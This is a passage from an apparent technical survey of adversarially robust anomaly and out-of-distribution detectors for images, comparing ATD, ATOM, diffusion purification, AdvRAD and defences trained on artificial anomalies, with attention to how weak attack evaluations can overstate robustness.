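Azizmalayeri and colleagues' defence, ATD, starts with a classifier trained by HAT. It removes the last layer and uses the rest to extract features that small perturbations can't easily change. A second network, the generator, generates features that resemble those of normal images, and a third, the discriminator, learns to tell the real normal features from the generated ones. The discriminator's output gives the anomaly score.

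The discriminator also trains on real anomalies, which are photographs of food. PGD perturbs these photographs and the normal images but not the invented features, because the generator already makes those hard to recognise. Perturbing the features as well did not help in the developers' experiments.

ATD's robustness depends more on its robust features than on the adversarial training of its discriminator. When both normal and anomalous inputs were attacked at 8/255, its AUROC was 0.693. This fell to 0.029 when an ordinary network supplied the features, and to 0.511 when the robust network was kept but the discriminator was not adversarially trained.

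ATD is also much less robust when the anomalies resemble the normal images, which its average doesn't show. Under the two-sided attack, its AUROC was 0.937 against flowers and 0.902 against handwritten digits, but 0.470 against TinyImageNet, a varied collection of small photographs. It was 0.380 against CIFAR-100, which the average leaves out. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, it was 0.138 under the two-sided attack and 0.322 under a miss attack alone.

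ATD's developers tested it harder than they tested the other defences. They ran 100 steps of PGD against ATD and ten against most of the others, and ATD's results stopped falling after about 50 steps. They also ran AutoAttack against ATD, which lowered the two-sided AUROC only from 0.693 to 0.688 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.553 to 0.545 on CIFAR-100.

Other parts of the test were weaker. PGD used a single random start for each image. In a transfer test, ATD kept an AUROC of at least 0.865 against perturbations computed on seven other detectors, but each perturbation was computed in only one step. The AutoAttack result is better evidence, though it comes from the same researchers, and a small difference between the results of two attacks can also mean that both miss the same adversarial examples.

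### Two very different results for ATOM

One result in the ATD paper seems to contradict the earlier re-test of ATOM. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ATOM had an AUROC of 0.728 under a miss attack at 8/255, almost the same as ATD's 0.739. Meinke and colleagues had found between 0.002 and 0.150 with a third of the budget. The two tests differ in almost everything except the normal images:

| | Meinke and colleagues | Azizmalayeri and colleagues |
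|---|---|---|
| Budget | 2.6/255 | 8/255 |
| Attack | Several methods and many starting points | 100 steps of PGD, one random start |
| Anomalous images | CIFAR-10, house numbers, classrooms, smooth noise | Average over eight collections, without CIFAR-10 or house numbers |
| Model | Released by ATOM's developers | Not stated |
| Score attacked | The final detection score | Not stated for ATOM |
| AUROC | 0.002 to 0.150 | 0.728 |

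The choice of anomalies may explain part of the gap. The eight collections include iSUN, which raised the averages of the retrained CIFAR-10 models. They don't include CIFAR-10, which is among the hardest anomalies for a CIFAR-100 detector. The average of 0.728 could also include a few very low results.

Which trained model is tested may matter even more. Meinke and colleagues trained their own ATOM on CIFAR-100, and it was far more robust than the released one. Its AUROC was between 0.503 and 0.807 on the same four collections at a budget of 0.01, but fell to between 0.104 and 0.235 at 8/255. Its classification accuracy was only 68%, compared with 77% for an ordinary network. ATD's developers might have trained a version that holds up better at the larger budget.

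The third possible explanation is that the attack failed. ATOM's training encourages the flat regions described earlier, so PGD from a single random start may have found no usable gradient. Perturbing only the normal images reduced ATOM's AUROC to 0.089, and perturbing the anomalies as well reduced it only slightly further, to 0.085, so the scores of the highest-scoring anomalies hardly changed. This is consistent with a failed attack, but it would also happen if ATOM were robust around those anomalies.

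The released CIFAR-100 model is not robust, because Meinke and colleagues found perturbations that defeat it. The 0.728 shows at most that another version might be robust against some anomalies. The 0.728 also makes ATD's figures a little less certain, because they came from the same PGD procedure and the researchers report no AutoAttack result for ATOM that might show how much PGD missed.

### An adversarially trained classifier as a baseline

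Both re-tests found that classifiers trained adversarially on normal images alone were surprisingly hard to fool. HAT's results are one example. Meinke and colleagues provide another, with a CIFAR-10 classifier that other researchers had trained to resist label attacks at 8/255. They used its confidence as the detection score and ran a miss attack at 0.01:

| Anomalous images | No attack | After the miss attack |
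|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.753 |
| House numbers | 0.900 | 0.840 |
| Classrooms | 0.897 | 0.829 |
| Smooth noise | 0.945 | 0.857 |

The released ATOM model scored only 0.144 against CIFAR-100 at this budget, although its training included perturbed anomalies. Robustness to label attacks seems to make the classifier's outputs change slowly over much of the image space, including around images of objects absent from its training data.

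The classifier is less accurate as a result, at 87.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Before any attack, it also detects anomalies less well than a network trained with Outlier Exposure, which reached 0.961 against CIFAR-100 when it used web images as example anomalies. At 8/255, a budget three times as large, HAT's average under a miss attack was only 0.648 with its best scoring rule. Still, any new OOD defence ought to beat a classifier of this kind, and most older defences did not in the larger of the two re-tests.

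### Why purifying the image first fails

One defence for industrial inspection, called purification, uses a diffusion model like the one in AdvRAD to clean each photograph before the detector scores it. The model adds noise and then removes it, which should erase the attacker's small changes. Purification is appealing because a factory can keep the detector it already has.

Cao and colleagues tested purification with the detector CFA on the toothbrush images, where PGD at 2/255 had reduced AUROC from 1.000 to zero. Purification raised AUROC under attack to 0.506 at best, which is no better than guessing. Stronger purification also made the detector worse on unattacked images.

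Purification fails because the model can't distinguish an attacker's perturbation from a defect. Noise strong enough to hide the perturbation also hides fine details such as a bent bristle. The model fills in the missing details based on its training on defect-free brushes, so it draws a straight bristle, and CFA receives a picture of a good brush. Weaker noise preserves the bent bristle but also much of the perturbation.

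An OOD detector for photographs might be affected less, since an anomalous object usually fills much of the image and remains recognisable under weak noise, whereas a defect may cover only a few pixels.

AdvRAD avoids this problem by scoring the difference between the photograph and the cleaned version. If cleaning erases a defect, which would ruin purification, the defect shows up in that difference. To evade detection, an attacker has to make the model reproduce the defect or fade it in the photograph itself.

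This is a good reason to expect AdvRAD to do better than purification, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. AdvRAD's random noise also makes it hard to test, and its reported results under attack come from its developers.

### Defences trained on artificial anomalies

Most newer defences try to supply the anomalies that normal training data lack. RODEO generates anomalous images that resemble normal ones, and COBRA severely distorts normal images. AROS creates artificial feature vectors instead of images. PatchGuard adds artificial defects to images of products. Because the locations of these defects are known, it can train a vision transformer to withstand attacks on both the image score and the anomaly map.

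With artificial anomalies, attacks during training can push scores in both directions. The main risk is that real anomalies differ from the artificial ones, which may be why RODEO did poorly on industrial defects.

The results given earlier for RODEO, COBRA, AROS and the defence from the 2025 few-shot study all come from the methods' own developers. They can't be used to rank the methods, because the images, budgets and attacks differ. On MVTec AD, for example, a larger budget alone more than halved COBRA's AUROC. A fair comparison would need to test every method on the same images, with the same budget and an attack designed for that method's score.

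The few-shot defence's AUROC of 0.671 on MVTec AD is somewhat more trustworthy than a result from plain PGD, because it was measured under an attack designed for that defence. The tests of COBRA and AROS had the weaknesses described earlier.

Independent re-tests of ATD and these newer defences are hard to find. Several of the papers also share authors. Mirzaei is the first author of the RODEO, COBRA and AROS papers, and Nafez co-wrote the COBRA paper before leading the work on PatchGuard. Azizmalayeri and colleagues thank Mirzaei for discussions of ATD. Researchers who know each other's methods can build good attacks on them, but they may also share habits, such as relying on long runs of PGD from random starting points, which can still stall in flat regions around anomalies.
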